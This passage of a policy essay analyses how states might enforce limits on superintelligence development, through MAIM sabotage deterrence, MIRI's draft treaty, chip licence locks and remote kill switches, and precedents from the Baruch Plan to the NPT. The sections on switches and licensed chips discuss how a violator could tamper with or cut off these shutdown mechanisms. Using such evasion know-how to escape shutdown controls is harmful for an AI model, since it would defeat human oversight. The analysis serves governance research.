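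A treaty would remove much of this difficulty by setting a training threshold that every party has accepted. If a government then announced that it would exceed the threshold, other states would not have to judge whether it was breaking the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise expect inspections to let states commit to earlier and more precise limits. They present MAIM partly as a way to bring about inspections, because states will not hurry to accept them without a strong reason. A treaty could supply the precise line that MAIM lacked as first proposed, and MAIM could supply a means of enforcement, which most treaties lack.

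### Dispersal, hardening and rebuilding

Sabotage works only while projects are vulnerable, and their owners can make them less so. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can spread training over many sites, move it after an attack, put data centres underground or rebuild them. In *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI (the institute Yudkowsky co-founded), David Abecassis also questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Mazarr doubts that either great power could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In the simulation discussed in the last section, even strikes on several dozen targets caused only a limited delay.

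Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening takes a long time, slows the state that attempts it, and would warn everyone else. They hope sabotage would delay superintelligence for some years, until governments can put a more verifiable arrangement in place, but they do not claim it would permanently stop a state determined to rebuild.

The reply about cost is reasonable while the race is close, because money and time spent on bunkers are not available for research. It is less persuasive when a government has planned its breach, because that government can harden its sites before announcing the breach, perhaps while the agreement is still in force and its rivals have slowed down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attack alone, which it calls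 dangerously unstable. The milder steps of the ladder would no longer be available, leaving only the kind of strike that Yudkowsky proposed.

### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Sabotage may be too risky to attempt even if it would succeed, because the target can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

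Hendrycks and Khoja use essentially this policy to show that a vague threat can work. If the policy does protect American infrastructure from severe cyberattacks, it will presumably also protect American AI projects from them, and China would need such attacks to make MAIM work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the pursuit of superintelligence is the source of escalation and that sabotage can be a proportionate form of self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also think that having a ladder of responses is safer than having none, since countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might otherwise go straight to preventive war.

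Governments would have to change their attitudes considerably. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and cite *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, among other sources. They allow for an exception like the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a shift in power, and think it would be most likely if a recursion were plainly under way. By then, little time might remain for milder measures. Delaney notes that attacks on AI facilities in the United States would also seem less outlandish once fighting had begun over Taiwan.

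### Formal models and estimates

A model by the financial economist David Tan shows why the danger of superintelligence may not restrain a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that could each deploy a system of this kind. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that the system is safe, D the cost of the disaster if it is not, and I the cost of deployment. In the simplest case the winner takes everything, and the payoffs are

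- for the state that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the state that waits: −(1 − π)D

The disaster strikes both states, so it cancels out when a state compares its options. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/π. If π is 0.5 and I is 1, that threshold is 2, whether D is 10 or 10,000. In a nuclear stand-off, however, a state that waits stays safe and gets a payoff of zero. If π is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, the threshold rises to (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With the same values of π and I, and D at 100, the threshold is 102, and a more destructive war raises it further.

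Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other goes ahead. He does not include sabotage, but it is simple to add. Let p be the chance that a state which waits can disable its rival's project. Deploying first is then better only if

V > (I + p(1 − π)D) / π

When p is 0, the formula describes Tan's race, and when p is 1, it has the form of the nuclear stand-off. At 0.5, with the same numbers as before, the threshold is 52. A state that trusts its ability to stop a rival therefore has less need to race, whether or not its threats affect the rival. This supports MAIM, although the formula leaves out the cost of sabotage and the risk of war. The threshold also depends heavily on p, whose value critics of sabotage dispute, and is only 7 if p is 0.05.

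Other models cover choices made before a race begins. Tan cites one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint by both sides can be stable if the harm from losing control outweighs the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly calculates when pausing is in a state's own interest. In these models, the danger itself leads states to hold back, so sabotage isn't needed.

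Delaney's review gives rough probabilities for each step of the argument, assuming the United States is ahead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that China would launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements, but he does not dismiss the scheme, and he still concludes that it will probably not slow AI by even half a year.

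### Whether it would bind both great powers

In principle, MAIM applies to every country. Its proponents told American readers of TIME that rivals would not tolerate an American monopoly, but they also described the scheme as a way "to maintain strategic advantage" and to restrict rivals' ambitions. A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether its main purpose is to restrain every country or to preserve an American advantage.

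The United States would be more exposed to sabotage than China in some respects. If it has the lead, others would want to stop its projects first. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, which have close government ties and work in a society with few limits on surveillance, although Chinese firms do publish many of their models. Delaney notes that Russia would have a particular interest in sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

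The United States is also well placed to refuse. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which it commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its data centres and hides its projects' progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines, and it would keep open the possibility of an American victory. Two RAND proposals from 2026 also aim to make American AI difficult to attack, but in order to calm the rivalry. Mazarr wants both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States to disperse and defend its facilities in case the promise fails. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the country's AI industry more resilient without disrupting technological progress. If Washington followed either plan,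 China would find MAIM much harder to apply.

China could also refuse, because it too can threaten nuclear retaliation and can disperse and harden its data centres. A country with a few large data centres and no nuclear weapons lacks this protection, so MAIM would constrain it even without its consent. MAIM would constrain the United States and China mainly while they chose to leave their projects visible and exposed, which is a form of consent without a treaty.

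A government in open breach would have strong reason to withdraw that consent. Hendrycks and Khoja say that other states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", but they do not say what those steps would be against a country with nuclear weapons.

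## A draft treaty tested against an American or Chinese breach

In November 2025 Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty sets out what other states may do to a violator, up to military attack. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to this.

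The parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These limits are low enough that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times the maximum to train its V3 model.

Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, so the parties would control those too. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach the banned level, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use. The parties would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because it would let smaller clusters do the same work.

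Under Article II, the parties would presume that any unauthorised development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to guess the developer's aim as it would under MAIM.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement and could act only by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, subject to a veto by either member. Scher and colleagues argue that this structure reflects who leads in AI, and that a small Council can change the rules quickly.

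### A Chinese breach, clause by clause

Suppose the agreement has been in force for some years when China announces that it no longer trusts the United States to comply. It expels the inspectors from a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s and begins a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. If those chips ran as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume for a cluster of 16, they would pass the limit in under three hours and finish the run in about twelve days. Suppose also, as in the table, that the United States complains as soon as training starts.

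| Time since training began | Step in the agreement | Computing done, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | China must acknowledge the complaint | 13 |
| 5 days | China must explain itself | 43 |
| 6 days | Inspectors enter, if the Council approved this on day 5 | 51 |
| 12 days | None; the run is complete | 100 |
| 12 months | Withdrawal takes effect, if China gave notice on the first day | 3,100, if training continued |

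The assumed efficiency is optimistic, and China might first have to undo inspectors' restrictions on the links between chips. If Beijing announced the run months ahead, Washington could also complain earlier and complete most of the procedure before training began. But the voting rules are a bigger problem than the deadlines.

The complaint falls under Article XI, whose deadlines of 36 hours and 5 days are shorter than the 10 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention because Scher and colleagues hope states will then wait for a ruling before attacking. But China has little to clarify in an open breach.

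Washington could next request a challenge inspection of a suspected site under Article X. If the Council approves, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Approval requires consensus, so China can block it. MIRI modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state has a vote. China has already announced its run, but blocking the inspection would keep inspectors from finding out whether it has a second site. The United States would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

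If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. These measures also need consensus, so if China broke the treaty, it would have to agree to its own punishment. Going to the UN Security Council would not avoid this problem, because China has a veto there too.

Article XII avoids the deadlock by letting any party act alone. The party needs credible evidence that a state is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. These "Protective Actions" include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They are a last resort, after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but a party may skip the milder steps in an emergency. With twelve days left,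 Washington could reasonably claim an emergency.

The party that acts must try to spare civilians and may not seek territory or regime change. It must also publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, so the other side would at least know how to end the pressure.

For a nuclear-armed target, the most important part of Article XII is a promise by all parties not to treat such an action as aggression and not to retaliate. China would have made that promise when it joined, but by the time the United States relied on it, China would already have broken the treaty's main prohibition. A government that had done that would be unlikely to honour a clause that exposes it to bombing.

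Afterwards the Council would review whether the American action had been justified. The United States could block any finding against itself, just as China could block a finding about the training run. Article XII of an earlier text, which accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, would have required the Council to report on each action to a conference of all the parties. The November draft omits this requirement, so the other members would have even less say.

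### If the United States broke the agreement

With the roles reversed, Washington could block the Council and Beijing would have to act alone, with fewer options. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes a very narrow supply chain in which American companies design most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-making machines. China is trying to reproduce every step, but its progress is slow. The United States and its partners could therefore cut China off from the best new chips. China could do the same to the United States only with help from Taiwan and the Netherlands or by stopping Taiwan's exports by force, and neither embargo would slow a twelve-day run.

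China also has few ways of hitting a data centre on the American mainland with conventional weapons. A long-range missile would look like a nuclear attack until it landed. Sabotage and cyberattacks would be less dangerous, but the earlier objections to using them under MAIM would still apply.

Any other party could invoke Article XII too. Russia, for example, could join the agreement and then sabotage an American data centre based on its own reading of the evidence. If the Council still consisted only of the United States and China, it could condemn Russia for abusing the article only if both members agreed, and during an American breach they probably would not.

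The injured power might instead join the race. The MIRI team acknowledge that states with their own chips may abandon the agreement and do so if they are not certain they can stop the project. Both the United States and China would still have chips, because the agreement leaves their data centres standing so that people can keep using existing AI. Joining the race carries no immediate risk of nuclear war, and most governments would probably find it the easiest option to explain to their public.

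### Leaving with twelve months' notice

A government could withdraw legally under Article XV if extraordinary events had endangered its country's supreme interests, which is standard wording in arms control. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to send all its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties.

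A state that withdrew to train a large model would have to give up the equipment it needed, and keeping that equipment would be an open breach. The year's notice is therefore useful mainly as a warning, and only if the state waits until the year is over before it starts training. The departing state would also still be on the Council, so it could refuse to approve any destination for its chips.

After the year is up, the remaining parties could still take Protective Actions, including strikes, against a great power that had left. But the former member would no longer be bound by the signatories' agreement not to retaliate.

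### Iraq, Iran and North Korea

Scher and colleagues give precedents for each article but warn that these show only that a measure is politically possible, not that it will work. For Protective Actions, they cite Iraq and Iran. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq's obstruction led to Operation Desert Fox, an American and British bombing campaign in December 1998. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

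Something similar has happened in Iran, where the fighting has gone on since MIRI published its draft. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that their attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium enrichment plants then known to be operating. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that it brought further strikes on nuclear sites.

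In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) also reports that Russia and China had tried to prevent the meeting. Known enrichment at the bombed plants appears to have stopped for almost a year and a half, a real delay.

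The attackers lost knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025 and cannot verify what has become of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who think Iran may still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the bombing began that day and made the visit impossible.

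In the AI case, the equivalent of the missing uranium would be chips or copies of a model that survived in an unknown place. Inspectors would know where the declared clusters were before an attack, but the violator could respond by expelling them from every remaining site and then continue the breach in secret. Israel's decision to attack on the day of a planned inspection also gives reason to doubt MIRI's hope that states will wait for the dispute procedure to finish.

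Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when others bombed it. The draft's closest precedent for a nuclear-armed state is North Korea, where the response was much weaker. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, after which the Security Council imposed sanctions. Scher and colleagues admit that this did not stop the programme, and Perry World House sees no North Korean interest in slowing the development of missiles that can carry the warheads. Nobody has attacked North Korea's nuclear sites. Its nuclear weapons cannot be the whole reason, since its artillery could devastate Seoul before it had them. Still, the draft contains no example of a state using force to stop a nuclear-armed country's weapons programme.

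Sanctions on the scale of those against North Korea would also be harder to organise against either great power. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, suggested treating violators as pariah states, as most countries treat North Korea. Most countries with many AI chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both, and the MIRI team count on this to help the two powers bring others into the agreement. If one of the two broke the agreement, the same dependence would discourage others from punishing it.

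### Breakout time since the draft

If states dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues knew that leaving chips in existence would shorten this breakout time, but they preferred to keep the benefits of existing AI and rely on monitoring. Their draft treaty would let the Council cap yearly chip production so that no country could build up spare capacity.

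Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take. Suppose it would take C operations with the methods of a given year, that a violator's chips perform r operations a day, and that better methods cut the requirement threefold each year, which is the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite. After n years, the training takes

C / (r × 3ⁿ) days

If C is 10²⁸ and the violator has a million H100-equivalents, training takes about 117 days at first, 39 days after one year and 13 days after two. The research restrictions are supposed to hold n at zero once the agreement is in force, but they don't undo earlier progress. A year has passed since MIRI published the draft, and AI progress has not slowed. At the historical rate, the limit would now have to be about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to give the same protection as 10²⁴ would have in November 2025.

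The trend may also understate the change. Scher warned in August 2025 that a treaty would be much harder to verify once AI systems did most AI research, because inspectors would have to monitor the work of existing models as well as the training of new ones. At the time, he and his colleagues did not think existing models could contribute much to that research. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. Before starting any forbidden training run, a violator could put thousands of copies of an existing model to work on better training methods, and the cap on training would not count this computing. The draft bans such research, but a government preparing a breach would ignore the ban, and the work would look much like ordinary chatbot use.

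The violator would also start from better models than it could have had in 2025. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would cause little delay, since the data centre in the Chinese example could perform that many operations in about 17 minutes.

With breakout times this short, sanctions would have no chance to work, and governments would have only days to decide whether to attack. That makes it more attractive to set up the means of enforcement beforehand.

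### Switches, licences and data centres abroad

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger arrangements that they left out of the draft. States would set them up while they still agreed:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either side could permanently shut down the other's chips.
- Manufacturers could build locks into all new AI chips, which would stop working unless several states kept renewing a licence.
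- States could place their main AI data centres in third countries, where others could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

The draft allows for chips that the Council can turn off remotely. This would not work against the United States or China, because the accused state could refuse its consent. Letting the rival state control the shutdown would remove this problem.

All three would make enforcers less likely to have to bomb a great power's territory. Licences have a further advantage, because enforcers only need to stop renewing them. The violator would then have to demand renewal, perhaps with nuclear threats, and nuclear-armed states have a poor record of getting their demands met that way. A violator might defeat a switch by cutting its data centres off from outside signals, but chips that depend on a licence would still stop when it ran out.

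But a data centre could keep computing until its licence expired. If the licence lasts 30 days, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform more than 250 times the permitted computing after the last renewal. A one-day licence would cut this to about nine times the limit, but a fault in the renewal system could then stop hospitals and banks from using their AI within a day.

The owner could also tamper with the hardware. In his talk, Scher called this a major security problem because a hostile state would have the chips. He and his colleagues cite an estimate by Aarne and others that good protection would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions available in months. That estimate concerns states that would face serious consequences if caught tampering. A state in open breach has accepted those consequences, so its engineers could take the chips apart without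 fear of being caught. If this took them a year, the lock would still have gained far more time than anything in the worked example.

Replacing the locked chips would take longer. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a country outside a coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The United States or China acting alone would find it easier, but would still have to rebuild much of the supply chain. The quickest way around the locks would be to use unlocked chips made before the agreement. The parties would have to find and retrofit those chips, or wait some years for them to wear out.

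Keeping a country's AI chips in data centres abroad would require no new technology. If the owner broke the treaty, the host could cut off its access to the chips. The host would have to withstand pressure from the owner, which might threaten it or send troops to take the chips back. Few countries with enough electricity could resist the United States or China on their own, but other powers could station soldiers at the site, as the Western allies did in West Berlin. An owner that lost access would still have copies of its models at home, but far fewer chips to run them on.

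Either government seems unlikely to accept such an arrangement today. Beijing could shut down American data centres during an unrelated crisis over Taiwan, and Washington could do the same to Chinese ones. The threat of retaliation might make both hesitate, but a country that relied less on AI would lose less from mutual shutdowns. Even a leader who feared superintelligence and wanted limits on AI could refuse to give a rival this much power over their country's economy.

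Production caps and licences for new chips would probably be easier to accept than switches in existing clusters, because a government would give up little when it signed. Military data centres would be the hardest to include. Article VII already allows less foreign access to sensitive sites, and armed forces would presumably refuse foreign switches there too. If those sites held enough chips, a violator could train models there.

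## The 1946 plan to punish atomic violators without a veto

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed a treaty that would punish any state that made them, without letting any great power veto the punishment. The MIRI draft lets China and the United States each block a finding against itself, which is the kind of power the 1946 plan tried to remove. American officials developed the 1946 plan in two stages, and the first relied on warning and contained no penalties.

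### Warning time in the Acheson–Lilienthal report

Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee on atomic controls, and five consultants under David Lilienthal did most of the work. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected the obvious scheme, in which states promise not to build bombs and inspectors check. Making fuel for power stations and explosive for bombs involves many of the same steps, so a country could switch from one to the other. A single plant of one common type would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to look for methods they might never have heard of.

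The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium supplies and own and run every dangerous plant, leaving safer work to states and companies. If a government ran a dangerous plant, others would know at once that it had broken the rules. The MIRI draft similarly presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. Barnard and colleagues did not think the Authority could defend the plants, and expected any UN guard to be little more than a token. They relied instead on the "year or more" the violator would need to make enough bombs to affect a war. They also relied on the Authority spreading its plants among many countries, so that others could use the ones on their own soil if they had to.

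During the drafting, one member of the group imagined the ruler of a fictional country, Ruritania, sending soldiers to seize a plant. While he spends about a year making a bomb, the other countries go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft bomb the plant first. Yudkowsky proposed something close to this for data centres in 2023.

Neither protection carries over well to AI. The Chinese training run in the last section took only twelve days. Spreading the plants was a way to restore the balance after a breach, because in 1946 several countries could then have made bombs and deterred one another. With AI, the same response would mean more forbidden training runs.

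### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan to the twelve-state UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch thought a warning was not enough. In his speech of 14 June, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for penalties fixed in advance for five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without its licence. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said.

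Baruch's main reason for removing the veto was speed. A state that seized a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and the Security Council could waste that time in debate. Baruch did not say what the penalties would be. He suggested that individuals might answer for violations, as German leaders were then doing at Nuremberg. But the Allies could hold those trials only because they had already won the war.

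A later American memorandum suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some steps towards making a bomb. This would have widened the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. An AI treaty could try the same, though the definition would bind only states that had accepted it.

Baruch had asked senior officers for advice. Admiral William Leahy, the President's chief military adviser, replied that only fear of punishment was likely to make people want to comply. He favoured automatic punishment by majority vote, although he expected trouble getting states to give up the veto. Generals and admirals were divided on the idea, and Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed it when they met Baruch's team.

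### The Soviet reply and the American bombs

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June with a draft convention. In a telegram, the American ambassador in Moscow quoted it as a proposal to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks (Smith, 1946). The Soviet plan put disarmament before international control, the reverse of the American order.

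| | American plan | Soviet proposals |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International control, beginning with uranium | A ban on atomic weapons and destruction of existing bombs |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or runs them | States keep them |
| Inspection | Free access for the Authority's staff | Little at first; later, periodic visits |
| Punishment | Penalties in the treaty, with no veto | Security Council sanctions, with the veto |

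At the end of July Gromyko denied that Moscow wanted to leave punishment to individual countries. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he argued that the Security Council could impose sanctions, that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that the only real guarantee was cooperation among nations. But the Soviet Union and the United States could each have vetoed such sanctions against itself.

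The Americans would not destroy their bombs first. Baruch had offered to stop making them and dispose of the existing ones once controls were working and punishments were in place. But according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), Admiral Turner privately reminded Baruch's team on 22 August that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its stocks. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, estimated that the stages leading to full control would take at least five years. In July, while the Commission was meeting, the United States had tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands.

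Baruch's team also had trouble deciding how to punish a violator if nobody had bombs. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile to use when the Security Council called for it. General Lemnitzer feared that if no international body held bombs, whoever built and used one first would benefit. Others pointed out that destroying every bomb would give the world much longer warning of a violation, because the violator would have to start from nothing. Keeping some would make punishment faster but leave weapons that somebody could seize.

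The Commission voted at the end of December 1946. Acheson had doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on, but Baruch got them, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Talks continued without agreement. By June 1948, the State Department (1948) said a Soviet vote in favour was unlikely and was telling its delegation what to do after a veto.

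### War whatever the voting rule

Acheson thought Baruch had led the United States into an insoluble problem. John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the UN, recorded Acheson's reasoning in a *Memorandum of Conversation* on 2 November 1946. Acheson told him that no sheriff can arrest a great power and that no sanction is automatic. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the world would divide almost at once into two blocs of roughly equal strength, and there would be war. That was already the situation without a treaty. He called the talk of enforcement "paper talk" because what mattered was whether governments would act.

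He compared atomic control with control of the opium trade. In the opium trade, states punish individuals, but a state that breaks an atomic treaty controls the police who would have to make the arrest. He also thought a government works only if about 95 per cent of its people accept it and fails if a fifth do not, and he applied this to the UN. He still wanted some enforcement system, as long as nobody relied on it too much.

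Other officials had doubts too. Doyle (1946), a State Department official, advised Acheson in June that it was unwise to raise enforcement before the Commission had worked out what the Authority would do. Papers Past's *Wallace Again* reported that Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, told Truman in a letter that the veto question was irrelevant and that nobody should have raised it. According to Acheson, even Herbert Swope, one of Baruch's associates, was tired of the argument.

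Baruch's rule would have had some use. A treaty without a veto gives states legal permission to act against a violator, which makes it easier for hesitant governments to join in. It also stops the violator from delaying everyone by calling for another vote. In 1946 the threat of punishment would have been fairly believable against the Soviet Union, which had no bomb to retaliate with. It would have been much weaker against the United States, and Acheson noted that Americans had only the Soviet Union in mind.

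The United States was unlikely to accept such a rule for its forces in general. American officials had supported the veto when they helped write the UN Charter because they would not let other countries send American troops into action. In 1948, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee repeated that every great power would oppose losing the veto over the use of force. Baruch asked for an exception only for atomic violations, but it could have required a great power to fight, or to submit to punishment, against its will.

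### Why the plan failed

The two sides came no closer when they discussed issues other than the veto, which suggests that the veto clause was not the main obstacle. The Soviet Union also rejected international ownership of plants and wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began. The clause did make it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse the plan, because Gromyko could defend the UN Charter without having to discuss uranium mines.

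The American monopoly explains more. The Authority would have begun by taking control of uranium supplies, which would have obstructed the Soviet bomb project while the United States still had its bombs. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, publicly called the plan a device for preserving the monopoly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have learned from nuclear history, reports the same explanation and cites Boudreaux and others, who infer that rivals will consider an agreement unfair if it locks in one country's technological lead. But the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and talks on the plan still failed afterward.

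Inspection was also a real obstacle. The plan would have brought foreign managers into Soviet industry, where they could have found military targets as well as violations. Moscow refused to accept permanent inspectors in the country, but it gave some ground. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council, according to documents from his files that the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned the previous month that the country's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification, so the concession may have been meant mainly for the public.

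The strongest evidence is that Stalin wanted a bomb. He began a crash programme to build one in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the programme, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. This is one man's recollection, but it fits the dates. Holloway warns that the attention Stalin and Molotov gave to the talks does not mean they thought agreement possible or even desirable.

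Stalin wanted a bomb partly because the United States had one, so it is hard to know whether he would have stopped if Truman had offered to disarm first. Such an offer would have been very risky while the Soviet Union refused close inspection. Dropping the veto clause alone would probably not have saved the plan.

American officials also expected their atomic monopoly to last longer than it did. Barnard and colleagues thought it would fade over five to twenty years, but it lasted only three more. A government that expects a long lead has less reason to make concessions early, when they are worth most to its rivals. Leaders in AI may also overestimate how long their lead will last.

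### The unequal bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, let the great powers keep their bombs. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear material. The five accept some inspection voluntarily.

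In return, the other parties receive a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise under Article VI, which obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline and no penalty for failing. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs at Bikini, tried to enforce this duty in 2014 by suing all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Six had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed the cases against the other three, Britain, India and Pakistan, without deciding whether they had broken any duty to negotiate.

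The unequal Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted much longer than the talks on Baruch's plan, and nearly every state has joined it. This is partly because the strongest powers lost little by signing. Many weaker states joined because a nuclear-armed ally protected them or because they wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs, and any member can leave with three months' notice. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left and built nuclear weapons.

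Pressure can strengthen these limits. Inspectors can report a violator to the Security Council for punishment, but the five permanent members can veto any punishment of themselves. The resentment this causes has not ended the treaty, but it makes agreement at the review conferences harder.

An AI agreement on this model would let the United States and China continue their most advanced work while forbidding it to everyone else. It would be far easier to enforce than a ban that also covered those two countries, and it could be useful if the main danger were the spread of harmful models to many countries. It would be less useful if the main danger were losing control of a superintelligence, because it would exempt the two countries most likely to build one first.

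## American and Soviet plans to attack China's nuclear programme, 1963 to 1969

China tested its first bomb in October 1964, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials had spent almost two years considering whether to stop China's nuclear programme by force. In 1969 the Soviet Union hinted that it might destroy China's nuclear sites, possibly with nuclear weapons. Neither superpower attacked, although China had no bombs when the Americans were considering it and very few in 1969. Anyone enforcing AI limits against China today would face a far larger arsenal.

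### Kennedy's search for a partner

President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would endanger the American position in Asia. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs his government's planning from declassified documents. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy found the prospect of a Chinese bomb intolerable and wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up its programme. That month Kennedy also told his advisers that the main purpose of the nuclear test ban he was negotiating with Moscow, without China, was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. He was therefore thinking of enforcing a treaty on a state that had not signed it, as Yudkowsky later proposed for AI.

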